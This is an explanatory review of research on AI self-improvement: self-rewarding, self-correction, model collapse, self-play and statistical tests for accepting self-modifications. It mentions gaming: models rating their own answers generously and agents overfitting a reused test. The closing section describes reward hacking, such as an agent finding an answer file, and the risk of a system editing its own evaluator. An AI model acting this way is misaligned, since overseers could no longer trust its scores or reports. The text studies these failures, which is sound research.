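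They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the answers it already rates highly. For their theory they use the simplest possible self-rating, the logarithm of the probability that the starting model π gives to an answer:

r(*y* | *x*) = log π(*y* | *x*)

Reinforcement learning on this reward usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best solution is then proportional to π(*y* | *x*) × exp(r/β), which with this reward simplifies to

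π_new(*y* | *x*) ∝ π(*y* | *x*)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, training sharpens the model's distribution by squaring every probability and rescaling. On a question with two possible answers, this raises a 60% chance of answering correctly to 69% and lowers a 40% chance to 31%. Average accuracy across one question of each kind stays at 50%. Sharpening raises average accuracy only when the model's confidence correlates with correctness across the training questions.

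Language models can often pick out their better answers. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, drawing 50 answers and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This often beat the usual method of choosing the most likely token at each step. On competition mathematics, Phi-3.5-Mini assigned noticeably higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones.

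The theory also requires coverage, meaning that the starting model must already give good answers enough probability. If the right answer turns up once in a million attempts, the 50 attempts given to a filter will almost never include it. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring unusual answers, but it still searches for answers that the starting model rates highly.

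### Evaluators from most to least reliable

The evaluators at the top of Chen and colleagues' ranking are the most reliable, but they apply to the fewest tasks.

| Evaluator | What it can judge | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether a formal proof follows from its axioms | Whether the formal statement captures the question that someone meant to ask |
| Test suite | Whether a program behaves correctly on the tested inputs | Faults on any other input, and poor design |
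| Known final answer | Whether the result of a problem matches the key | Faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result |
| Trained judge or reward model | Almost any output, including essays and plans | Errors unlike those in its training data, and errors that people also overlook |
| The same model, asked to judge | Any output the model can read | Errors that come from the model's own misconceptions |
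| The model's own probability for an answer | Any output at all | Every confident mistake |

A model can supply only the last two rows unaided. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B using its own judgments. The model wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more probable. Over three rounds, the model got better at following instructions and at judging. It scored higher than Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which another language model compares the responses.

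The improvement in judging is the important result because a self-sustaining loop needs it. But it did not carry over well to subjects with right and wrong answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes existing self-rewarding methods as performing poorly in mathematics, and tries judging individual steps instead. The scoring instructions may be part of the reason. In the five-point version reproduced in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a fluent but wrong proof could earn the first three points, which are given for relevance, for addressing a substantial part of the question, and for answering its basic elements usefully.

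Models also score their own answers generously. When Song and colleagues asked models to rate their own answers out of ten, every model's most common score was ten. If the reward is the model's log-probability, as in the theoretical analysis in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a correct answer to the same question whenever the model assigns the wrong one a higher probability.

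Combining several methods of judging helps a little, because their errors are partly different. For Qwen-2 72B, three methods each gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used alone, and requiring an answer to pass all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

### Correcting an answer, with and without help

A model can also use its judgement to revise a single answer without training. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The models struggled, and their performance sometimes fell after the correction. This is a bad sign for training, because a model that changes right answers to wrong ones would supply bad examples.

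The finding has held up in part. According to Chen and colleagues, later work has found that unaided self-correction still helps somewhat when the model can refer back to explicit requirements, such as a word limit, but helps much less in open-ended reasoning.

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash revise their own answers ten times in each of 144 sequences, covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In the half of the sequences with no outside check, the amount of text that changed per revision fell by 55% between the first two revisions and the sixth and seventh. In the other half, a single outside check at the third step, such as a calculation, raised the amount of change by 28%.

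The main measure is edit distance, the amount of text that differs between versions, but a low edit distance could also mean that the answer is finished. DeVilling reports a more relevant result, that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly as the revisions went on. The rebound after the check shows that the models started rewriting again, not that they improved. All three models were small and cheap, even by 2025 standards.

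Stronger models find more faults unaided. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested this on 2,000 responses with planted faults. The larger of two models fixed 86.3% of the faults without feedback and 95.6% with it. The smaller model fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. These results count against a general inability to self-correct, but planted faults are probably easier for a model to catch than its own, because it might never have made them.

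Good feedback does not guarantee improvement either. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with near-ideal feedback. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the correct answer, and with a full solution where one existed, and explained what had gone wrong. A filter hid the final answer. The solving models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, had up to ten attempts at each problem across nine sets of tasks.

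Jiang and colleagues compared the results with a target, the accuracy of an ideal model that fully used all the sound feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. After ten rounds, even the best models were 15–25% short of the target on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% short on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The AIME figure comes from only 30 problems. For the two versions of Claude, another model sorted the remaining failures by cause, and human checkers agreed with it in 96% of a sample. In 63–100% of the failures on each task, the model received clear, accurate feedback but did not manage to use it.

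Overconfidence, familiarity with the topic and the number of reasoning steps did not explain the failures, and different models got stuck on different questions. Preventing models from repeating earlier answers helped but didn't close the shortfall. "Resistance", the paper's word for these failures, may cover two problems. No model passed 20% on multiplication with unfamiliar hexadecimal rules, where a model may have interpreted the correction correctly but been unable to do the arithmetic. Either way, self-correction would need the ability to act on a correction as well as better judgement.

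Newer models show the same pattern in programming. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a 2026 study, had GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repair their own Python and Java programs. The first repair produced just over half of the total gain. Among the programs the models never fixed, roughly 38% stayed the same for ten attempts, rising to 49% when the model could see its full history of repairs. On the hardest benchmark, seeing that history lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 points.

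The best predictor of a successful repair was whether any of the model's five original attempts at the task had passed. If at least one had, a failing program was 36 times more likely to be repaired than if all five had failed. This is partly because some tasks are easier than others. Sharpening would also produce this pattern, since repair mostly recovers solutions that the model could already reach by trying again. The overall figures combine GPT-4 with much newer models, so they are a poor guide to how often today's best models fail to repair a program.

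### Self-training compared with training on true answers

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of how far a model's own judgement can replace an answer key. The test uses knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

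The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and then judged each one several times. The training program kept only those on which the judgements largely agreed, paired an accepted solution with a rejected one, and adjusted the weights to make the accepted one more probable. For comparison, the researchers ran the same training with labels from the true solutions. These are the accuracies of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on puzzles with two to eight people:

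| Training | Model judges its own solutions | True solutions supply the labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| One round, on puzzles with 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| A second round, on puzzles with 4–5 people | 44.8% | 53.3% |

Self-judgement gave about 62% of the gain from true labels after one round, and again after two, so the model learned a substantial amount without any answers. A self-judged round on the easy puzzles followed by a round with true labels on the harder ones also reached 53.3%, so using the model's own judgement on the easy puzzles did not lower final accuracy. With true labels on the easy puzzles and self-judgement on the harder ones, accuracy reached only 48.0%. The model needed outside labels for the problems it found hardest, which are also the problems a self-improving system would most need to learn from without them.

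The larger Gemma 3 12B came much closer. When it criticised and revised its solutions before training on them, its score rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training with true labels. This comparison makes self-training look somewhat better than it is, because the run with true labels did not include the revision step. Still, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, gained almost nothing, so the trend with size supports the view that the obstacle will fade, though three small models are not enough to show whether the trend continues.

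Two other results suggest caution. Self-training raised the chance that a single attempt was right, but barely changed the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right. The model had become better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. When Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on a broader set of questions, many without checkable answers, it gained only 1.6 points on one mathematics benchmark and 2.9 on another. They suspect that the model could not tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one, though the change in training questions could also explain the small gains.

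### Whether training the judge solves the problem

This section has so far treated a model's judgement as fixed by its earlier training. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) argues that judging is a skill a model can learn. The paper starts from the failure described above. When a model that had not been trained to judge repeatedly criticised and revised its own solutions, the scores it gave them kept rising but their accuracy did not improve.

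A model can often find a mistake when it sees a correct solution alongside the faulty one, and their method uses this ability. They run one model with two prompts. The "teacher" sees the reference solution and the "student" does not, and training makes the student's criticism resemble the teacher's. A further reward teaches the student to reach the right verdict. After training, the model judges solutions without seeing a reference.

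They tested this with Qwen3-8B on about 150 new mathematics problems that the model normally solves less than a fifth of the time. After up to 20 rounds of criticism and revision, it solved 20.6% of them with an untrained judge and 27.4% with the trained one. On science questions that it had failed at every attempt in an earlier screening, accuracy rose from 1.5% without a judge to 21.0% with one. Training improved the judge's criticism as well as its verdicts. When the researchers replaced all verdicts with the correct ones, so that only the criticism differed, accuracy was 3.2 points higher with the trained judge's comments than with the untrained judge's.

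The trained judge also helped the model learn. Wu and Raghunathan took a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it further using the judge's criticism. Its first-attempt accuracy on the hard problems, without the judge, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of extra ordinary training produced no gain.

These strong results refute the idea that a model's ability to find its own errors is stuck at its starting level, but they do not show that a model can do without outside answers. The teacher needs reference solutions, and the reward for correct verdicts needs an answer key. In one variant, Wu and Raghunathan removed the reference solutions and let the model criticise itself. Over both sets of mathematics problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, close to the full method's 31.2%, though the full method led by about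 four points after 20 rounds. The reward in this variant still came from comparing the final answer with the known one, so the model needs an answer key during training, though not when it is used.

That would be enough if the skill carried over to subjects without answer keys. In mathematics it carried over to new problems, and the researchers had removed test problems that closely resembled the training ones. They applied the whole recipe again for science, so that result provides little evidence about transfer between subjects. They leave code and open-ended reasoning as open questions.

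An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train a judge on mathematics, freeze it, and use its verdicts as the only reward for training a model in another subject. For this model, they would use the true answers only to score it at the end. They would train two comparison models with the same amount of compute, one rewarded by an untrained judge and the other by the true answers. If the trained judge produced nearly all the gain that true answers did, including on problems the starting model had failed in hundreds of attempts, the supply of outside answers would no longer limit training in that subject.

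To test recursive self-improvement, the experiment would need a second stage in which the improved model trains the next judge without new true answers. Song and colleagues' cross-tests give a reason to expect trouble at that stage, since each better generator makes mistakes that are harder to catch. If the shortfall against true answers stayed small over several such generations, the judge would be keeping up with the generator, but if it widened, the system would still need an outside source of correct answers.

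## What happens when self-training is repeated

One round of self-training can improve a model, but recursive self-improvement needs the gains to continue round after round. Each round trains on the output of a model that earlier rounds have changed, so small errors can build up. How much they build up depends largely on what each round uses besides the model's output, such as old human text, an answer key or a program that runs the model's code.

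### How a model loses what it rarely produces

Model collapse is the loss of rare patterns, and then of quality, when developers repeatedly train models on model-made data. It can happen even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose that 1% of the sentences in some human text use a rare construction, and a model has learned that frequency exactly. The model writes 100 sentences, and a second model learns from those alone. The chance that none of the 100 sentences contains the construction is

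0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the construction is missing from the sample, the second model gives it a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model can learn it. If the construction survives, it may have appeared once or three times. The next generation starts from that new frequency and can still lose it. With samples of 100, the construction eventually disappears in 99% of such chains and ends up in every sentence in the other 1%.

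Larger samples slow the loss of diversity. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) measures diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. When each generation learns only from *N* outputs of the last, expected diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/*N* each time. It halves after 69 generations if *N* is 100, and after about 693,000 if *N* is a million. Rare patterns can still be lost, since one that occurs on average once in a million outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from the larger sample.

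Real networks add errors of their own. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out that a network may be unable to represent its data exactly, and that training may miss the best fit. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and trained each later generation on text produced by the one before. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34, where a lower score means better prediction of real text. When later generations kept none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points.

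Performance fell only slightly when a random 10% of the original data was kept, although those runs also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five. Later models increasingly produced text to which the original model assigned high probability. They also produced some text that the original model would never have produced, so their output was shifting as well as becoming less varied.

### Keeping the old data

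Developers usually keep their old data when they generate more. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories, then used each generation of models to produce the same amount of text for training the next. Test error rose with every generation when the new text replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when they kept the original stories and all the generated text.

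The larger training set was not the whole reason. In a control, the researchers discarded the old data but generated enough new text to match the size of the growing collection. The models still got worse, though more slowly. A simplified linear model shows why. If the error added by the first generation is 1, the later generations add to it as follows:

| What the developer does | Error added by generation *i* | Total after 100 generations |
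|---|---|---|
| Replaces the data each time | 1 | 100 |
| Replaces it with ever larger synthetic sets | 1/*i* | 5.2 |
| Keeps everything and adds to it | 1/*i*² | 1.6 |

The last total never exceeds 1.65, however long the process runs. This bound on the error counters the claim that recursive training must end in collapse, but a model whose error stays bounded may not be improving. In a test with image models, keeping all the data slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

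### How small the outside share can be

By the tenth generation of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulating runs, the original stories make up only a tenth of the training data. It might seem that a loop needs some minimum share of outside data to stay accurate, but Zenil and colleagues show that the share can shrink towards zero. In their model, *P* is the outside distribution, *Q* is the model's distribution, and α is the share of outside data in round *t*:

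Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Each round multiplies the remaining difference between *Q* and *P* by 1 − α. If the outside share α falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the difference shrinks to a hundredth of its original size after 99 rounds and keeps approaching zero. If α falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the difference never falls below half its original size. The difference approaches zero if the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit; otherwise, some of it remains.

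That calculation leaves out sampling error. To make this error vanish too, Zenil and colleagues add the condition that the number of outside examples per round also grows without limit, so the developer needs more outside data every round even as its share of the total approaches zero. In their example, a round with a 1% outside share has 10,000 examples, 100 of them from outside. By the time the share has fallen to 0.1%, a round has a million examples, 1,000 of them from outside.

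The result depends on three assumptions: *P* never changes, each model copies its training mixture apart from sampling error, and nothing selects the better outputs. Under these assumptions, a model can at best become a perfect copy of *P*, and without outside data only sampling error would change it.

Many practical systems violate the last assumption. A chess program can generate all its own games, but the rules determine who won. A proof checker or a measurement of a program's running time serves the same purpose, so Zenil and colleagues do not count these systems as closed loops, even when people contribute almost none of the data. Loops in which the model evaluates its own work fall somewhere in between, because the model's misconceptions also affect which outputs are selected.

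The closest practical match is a model that trains on its own unselected text. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested this with OLMo-2, a family of open models with public pretraining data. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and trained on them. The average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the 7B model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the 13B model. In a one-round test on the 7B model, selecting text by the model's own perplexity also produced no gain.

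These losses are small, but the same amount of training on real text raised the 7B model's average and left the 13B model's about where it started. Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the diversity of the synthetic text and the scores, and suspect that the text's poor quality caused the losses. They also suggest that when self-training succeeds, the gains come from knowledge that people build into how they generate and filter the data. Their experiment fits that explanation but doesn't test it, because they deliberately used a simple procedure.

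### Better scores and fewer solutions

An answer key provides a much stronger signal, but it does not make the gains continue indefinitely. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters write 50 answers to each training question, then trained the models using the known answers to tell correct responses from incorrect ones. Over five rounds, Llama 2 7B improved by as much as 12 points on school mathematics. Across models and tasks, however, progress tended to stop or reverse slightly after four or five rounds.

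Wu and colleagues found that as Mistral-7B's scores rose with repeated self-training, its other abilities declined, a pattern they call self-improvement reversal. The model's answers became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. When it was trained on school mathematics, two of the three training methods lowered its accuracy on a separate algebra test. The third raised its overall accuracy because it solved more of the easy problems, but it did worse on the hard ones.

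Researchers also disagree about whether such training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve. Wu and colleagues collected the test problems that Mistral-7B solved after repeated training but had failed after the first round. They gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each, and it solved nearly all of them. They concluded that the later rounds had mainly improved how well the model chose among answers it could already produce. Qi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, in which self-training barely changed success over 32 attempts, also suggests this.

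Allowing many attempts can exaggerate a model's ability. On a multiple-choice test, guessing will almost always find the answer within 64 tries. Greater consistency can also make new tasks possible, because a model that can sometimes do each step of a task may still almost never complete the whole task. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it finishes about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it finishes 36% of the time. The next round of training could then use successful attempts that the earlier model would almost never have produced.

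The dispute extends to reinforcement learning. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes training Qwen-2.5 models on programming problems, with an outside program marking each attempt right or wrong. In one run, the 7B model's first-attempt success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Lin interprets the rise as the model sharpening abilities it already had, and the fall as the result of it narrowing to a few brittle habits. The rapid rise is consistent with sharpening, but Lin did not check in this run whether the starting model could solve the same problems with more attempts.

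The long run used a single random seed, but the rise and fall also appeared across several seeds when Lin trained 3B and 7B models in ten consecutive blocks of 20 steps. Part of the problem was the simple training rule, REINFORCE. The 7B model finished at 11.8% on average with REINFORCE and at 20.7% with GRPO, a rule that compares each attempt with others at the same problem. Using REINFORCE but carrying forward the best version from each block gave 22.2%, though from only three runs. Even under GRPO, the model lost about 17 points between its peak and the end of a typical block. A sound evaluator supplied feedback throughout, so a lack of outside information cannot explain the collapse.

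### Self-play with invented tasks

Self-play is the best case for improvement with little outside data. One copy of a model invents problems and another learns to solve them, so the problems can get harder as the solver improves. Absolute Zero checks its invented tasks and solutions by running code, which gives it an outside verifier. R-Zero checks answers only by whether the solver agrees with itself, so it is a more demanding test of whether a loop can run without outside help.

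*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how R-Zero trains two models in turn, a questioner that invents questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each question several times, and *s* is the share of its attempts that give the most common answer. The questioner earns its highest reward when *s* is one half, which is meant to indicate that the question is neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. It loses reward for questions worded like others in the same batch. R-Zero then collects new questions from the questioner, keeps those with *s* between 0.3 and 0.8, and trains the solver to give the most common answer to each.

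Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 46.2 to 49.1 in three rounds, but by round ten the score had fallen to 34.6. Li and colleagues traced much of the decline to the questions. The solver's answers vary when a question is hard, but also when the question lacks a condition or contradicts itself. R-Zero does not distinguish these cases, so it rewards the questioner for faulty questions and then selects them for training. By round five, only 39.5% of the generated questions were valid, and that share fell to 27.6% after filtering.

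To test whether faulty questions did the damage, the researchers trained the starting model on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were faulty in one set and repaired in the other by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. The final average was 46.5 with the faulty questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones.

Repetition was another problem. In round five, three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample of the training data. R-Zero's repetition penalty missed much of this because it compared wording, and it split the largest type into 22 separate groups.

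Li and colleagues changed both parts in a system called R-Quest. Before self-play began, they trained the solver to recognise faulty questions, using 1,943 examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled. These examples also made up 10% of the solver's training data in every later round. A frozen copy of the starting model compared each new question with eight others and rejected repeats. The results were very different:

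| Measure | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions in round 1 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions in round 10 | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
| Share of the five commonest question types in round 5 | 69.0% | 24.0% |
| Correct majority answers to valid questions in round 10 | 2.1% | 54.7% |
| Average mathematics score in round 10 | 34.6 | 51.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the training examples and also judged whether the later questions were valid, so R-Quest may have learned some of that model's peculiarities. The mathematics scores come from separate benchmarks and do not depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments of the questions. Removing the validity check brought back the late collapse, while removing the novelty check caused a milder decline. An overly strict novelty check also lowered scores, perhaps because it rejected harder versions of familiar questions.

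The solver also became a better judge during self-play. Its balanced accuracy at telling valid questions from faulty ones rose from 64.8% to 72.9% over ten rounds, where 50% is chance. When the researchers froze the judge instead, the best mathematics score was 1.7 points lower. The solver had some outside help in improving, however, because it trained again on the outside labels in every round.

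Other loops show the same early progress, followed by a plateau or a decline. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) calls this a common problem in self-training. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), agents that invent questions and search for the answers gained little or nothing after the second round. *EvoCoT* (2025), which has a model write its own reasoning for given questions and answers, found that most gains ended after one or two rounds. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), a system that invents questions about images reached its best scores by round six, and its scores then declined. The accuracy of its training questions fell from 68.5% in the first round to 43.6% in the eighth.

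*MM-Zero* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its image-and-text model was still improving when the experiment ended after five rounds, with an average of 56.6%. But five rounds may be too few to reveal a decline, since the visual agent's decline began only after about that many. The number of rounds is also a crude measure of how long a loop has lasted. In R-Quest, the solver trains for only 15 steps per round, or 150 steps in all ten rounds.

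### How much outside information is enough

Preventing a decline seems to take fairly little outside information. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language models needed only their original data set, and R-Quest needed fewer than 2,000 labelled questions. But R-Quest barely improved after the first five rounds. Its best score in those rounds was 51.64, and it reached 51.92 after ten.

R-Quest received outside information besides the labels. Its designers, rather than the training loop, studied R-Zero's failure and found that faulty and repeated questions were causing trouble. They took their examples from R-Zero's own training data. A small model can also use the judgements of a much stronger one, whereas the developers of the strongest model would have to rely on people, verifiers or experiments.

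Researchers could measure how much outside information self-play needs by running the same loop with 0, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 outside labels, for at least 30 rounds and with several random seeds. At each level, one version would receive all its labels at the start and another would receive them gradually. To show how much the loop contributed, a control model would train on the same labels with the same amount of computing, but without questions invented by the model. The held-out test would include problems that the starting model had failed to solve in a thousand attempts.

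If extra labels only raised the level at which progress stopped, each batch would give the loop a limited benefit. If scores kept climbing with a fixed set of labels, a lack of outside information would not be what stops current systems. If progress instead required a steady supply of new labels, the most useful figure would be the number of new labels needed for each further point of improvement. That number should fall over time if the system is getting better at improving itself.

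## Telling a real improvement from a lucky or gamed score

Self-training depends on judging individual answers. A system that changes itself must also judge whether each new version is better than the old one. The usual rule is to keep any version with a higher test score, but this fails when the higher score comes from luck or a flaw in the test.

### How large a test has to be

Suppose the old version would answer 70% of all relevant questions correctly and the new one 71%. A test contains only a sample of those questions, so its scores vary by chance. If answers are independent, the score of a 70% system on 500 questions has a standard deviation of about two points, twice the improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, with a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists, each version must answer about

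(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.01² ≈ 33,000 questions

Gains of this size matter in practice, as Lambert's estimate for post-training suggests.

Giving both versions the same questions can reduce the number needed to detect an improvement. The versions will usually agree on the very easy and very hard questions, and only the disagreements help show which version is better. If they disagree on 10% of the questions, with the new one right on 5.5% and the old one on 4.5%, about 7,800 shared questions are enough to detect the one-point difference. If they disagree on only 5%, with the same one-point difference, about 3,900 are enough. The reduction depends on the versions tending to get the same questions right. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on 42% of the questions, and using the same questions for both would not reduce the number needed.

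Choosing among many candidates makes luck a bigger problem. Take 50 candidates that are all really at 70%, and score each on a 500-question test. The expected best score is

70 + 2.25 × 2.05 ≈ 74.6%

where 2.25 is the expected maximum of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution, and 2.05 points is the standard deviation. A program that reports the winner's score would announce a gain of more than four points when nothing has improved. Testing the winner again on fresh questions removes the illusion, since its expected score there is 70%.

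### What a reused test gives away

New test questions are hard to produce, so most self-improving systems reuse the same test. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses the general problem with this. A held-out test gives a fair estimate only if whoever chose the candidate knew nothing about the test, but every reported result reveals a little about it.

Even one bit of feedback per attempt can reveal a lot about a test's answers. Suppose a program submits 100 sheets of random answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, and the only feedback is whether each sheet scored above half. The program reverses every answer on the sheets that didn't, then answers each question by majority vote across all 100 sheets. The combined sheet will score about 64%, although the program has never read a question. On new questions, the program would score 50%.

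A self-improving agent can do something similar unintentionally if it keeps whatever raised the score and builds its next proposals on that. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates this reuse of test results from two other sources of false gains: choosing the best of several candidates and testing over many rounds. Standard statistical corrections handle those two by counting the tests, but they fail under reuse because they assume that the candidates were designed without using results from the same questions.

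### Acceptance rules with error guarantees

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes an acceptance rule that works like a betting game. A program runs the old and new versions on the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. The stake starts at 1, grows by half whenever only the new version is right, and halves whenever only the old one is right. The program accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and by Ville's inequality the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The program can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 without weakening the guarantee.

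ZayxShawn tested this on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts, using a 40-question test. When answers varied randomly and no large gain was available, the usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On 120 fresh questions, 72–100% of the accepted changes showed no benefit, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. When the prompt contained a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove, PACE accepted only that repair. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well, so most of the benefit came from requiring real evidence rather than from PACE's particular test.

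The rule is less suited to small gains. A stake that grows or shrinks by half rises in the long run only if the new version wins more than 63% of the disagreements. In the example above, the improvement from 70% to 71% wins 55% of them, so the stake would tend to shrink however long the test continued. Smaller bets would fix this but make decisions slower. The guarantee also covers each candidate separately, so a 5% error rate allows up to ten false acceptances on average over 200 worthless candidates.

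A stricter rule limits the risk over the whole run. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proof that a rewrite is useful with statistical evidence that it raises a chosen score. The designer sets a total risk, say 5%, that the system will ever accept a change that is not an improvement. One way to divide it gives the *k*th test a risk of

0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1))

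or 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These shares never add up to more than 5%. The guarantee requires valid evidence gathered after the candidate is final, and a score whose definition stays fixed. The system must also be unable to edit the evaluator, the confirmation data or the record of risk already spent.

Wu and colleagues tested the Statistical Gödel Machine on choosing settings for a numerical program, where they could calculate the true value of each setting. When changes were accepted based on a quick check on eight tasks, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one useless or harmful change. With the Statistical Gödel Machine, none of 2,000 runs did, but it needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A plain 5% confirmation test for each candidate also let through no such changes and used slightly fewer evaluations, so this experiment is stronger evidence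 for confirming changes than for a shared risk budget.

They also trained an image classifier in two rounds. The first change raised accuracy by 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 on the confirmation images, and the system adopted it. The second raised accuracy by 0.43 points on the development images. On 25,000 confirmation draws, only the new classifier was right in 401 cases and only the old one was right in 405, and the system rejected the change.

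A stricter test misses more real improvements. In a simulation where the new version won 55% of the comparisons, Wu and colleagues calculate that their test had a 29% chance of accepting it at a 5% risk of false acceptance, but only a 4.6% chance at the lower risk left for the tenth attempt. At that lower risk, no test limited to the same 512 comparisons could have had more than a 14.6% chance of accepting it.

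They also prove a more general limit. If the total risk is fixed and the strength of the evidence from any one attempt is capped, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, even over an endless run. To keep improving under such a guarantee, a loop has to keep collecting stronger evidence.

Neither of these guarantees deals fully with reuse. REUSE, the rule that Sun and colleagues propose, lets the system see only whether it accepted a change and which one, never the scores. Those decisions still leak information, as the yes-or-no example shows, so REUSE divides its risk budget among all the sequences of decisions that could have led to the present candidate. Their number grows quickly, and so does the smallest gain the rule can reliably detect:

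smallest detectable gain = √(2*d* × ln(2/δ) / *n*)

Here *d* is the share of questions on which the versions disagree, *n* is the number of questions, and δ is the risk left for this comparison. With 10,000 questions, 10% disagreement, eight candidates per round and a total risk of 5%, the smallest detectable gain is 1.2 points in the first round. It rises to 3.1 points by round 100, after five accepted changes.

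Sun and colleagues tried this on a language model that spent 200 rounds revising a program for classifying forest land. Under existing acceptance methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were false improvements, and under REUSE none were. The final program's accuracy under REUSE was within 0.04 points of the best competing methods, so avoiding false improvements did not produce a noticeably better program. This is reassuring for systems that can tolerate some wasted changes, but less so for systems in which a bad change also affects how they choose later ones.

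*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes TRUST, a rule that accepts more risk to keep more improvements. TRUST limits the expected share of accepted changes that are harmful, and each accepted change lets it be somewhat more lenient with the next. On two reading benchmarks and one programming benchmark, it cut the average share of accepted changes that were not improvements from 45.59% to 2.78%, and final scores were higher than with stricter statistical rules.

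TRUST's guarantee allows each accepted change to make the system slightly worse, up to a tolerance the designer chooses. With a tolerance of one point, ten accepted changes could together make the system almost ten points worse without violating the guarantee. The designer also has to assume a maximum for how much reuse inflates the scores, and the guarantee holds only if the actual inflation stays within it.

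| Acceptance rule | What it keeps below a chosen limit | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | The chance of accepting any one candidate that is no improvement | Questions that can be treated as fresh for each candidate |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | The chance of accepting even one such candidate in the whole run | Valid new evidence each time and an evaluator the system cannot edit |
| REUSE | The same chance, when every round uses the same test | Hiding everything except the decisions from the system |
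| TRUST | The expected share of accepted changes whose loss reaches the tolerance | A correct limit on the inflation caused by reuse |

### When a higher score is the wrong goal

These rules can show that a score has really risen, but not that it still measures what its designers wanted. A statistical test therefore doesn't protect against reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. An agent that found the answer file would win almost every disagreement, so PACE would accept it after about eight of them, but PACE would usually not accept a genuine one-point gain.

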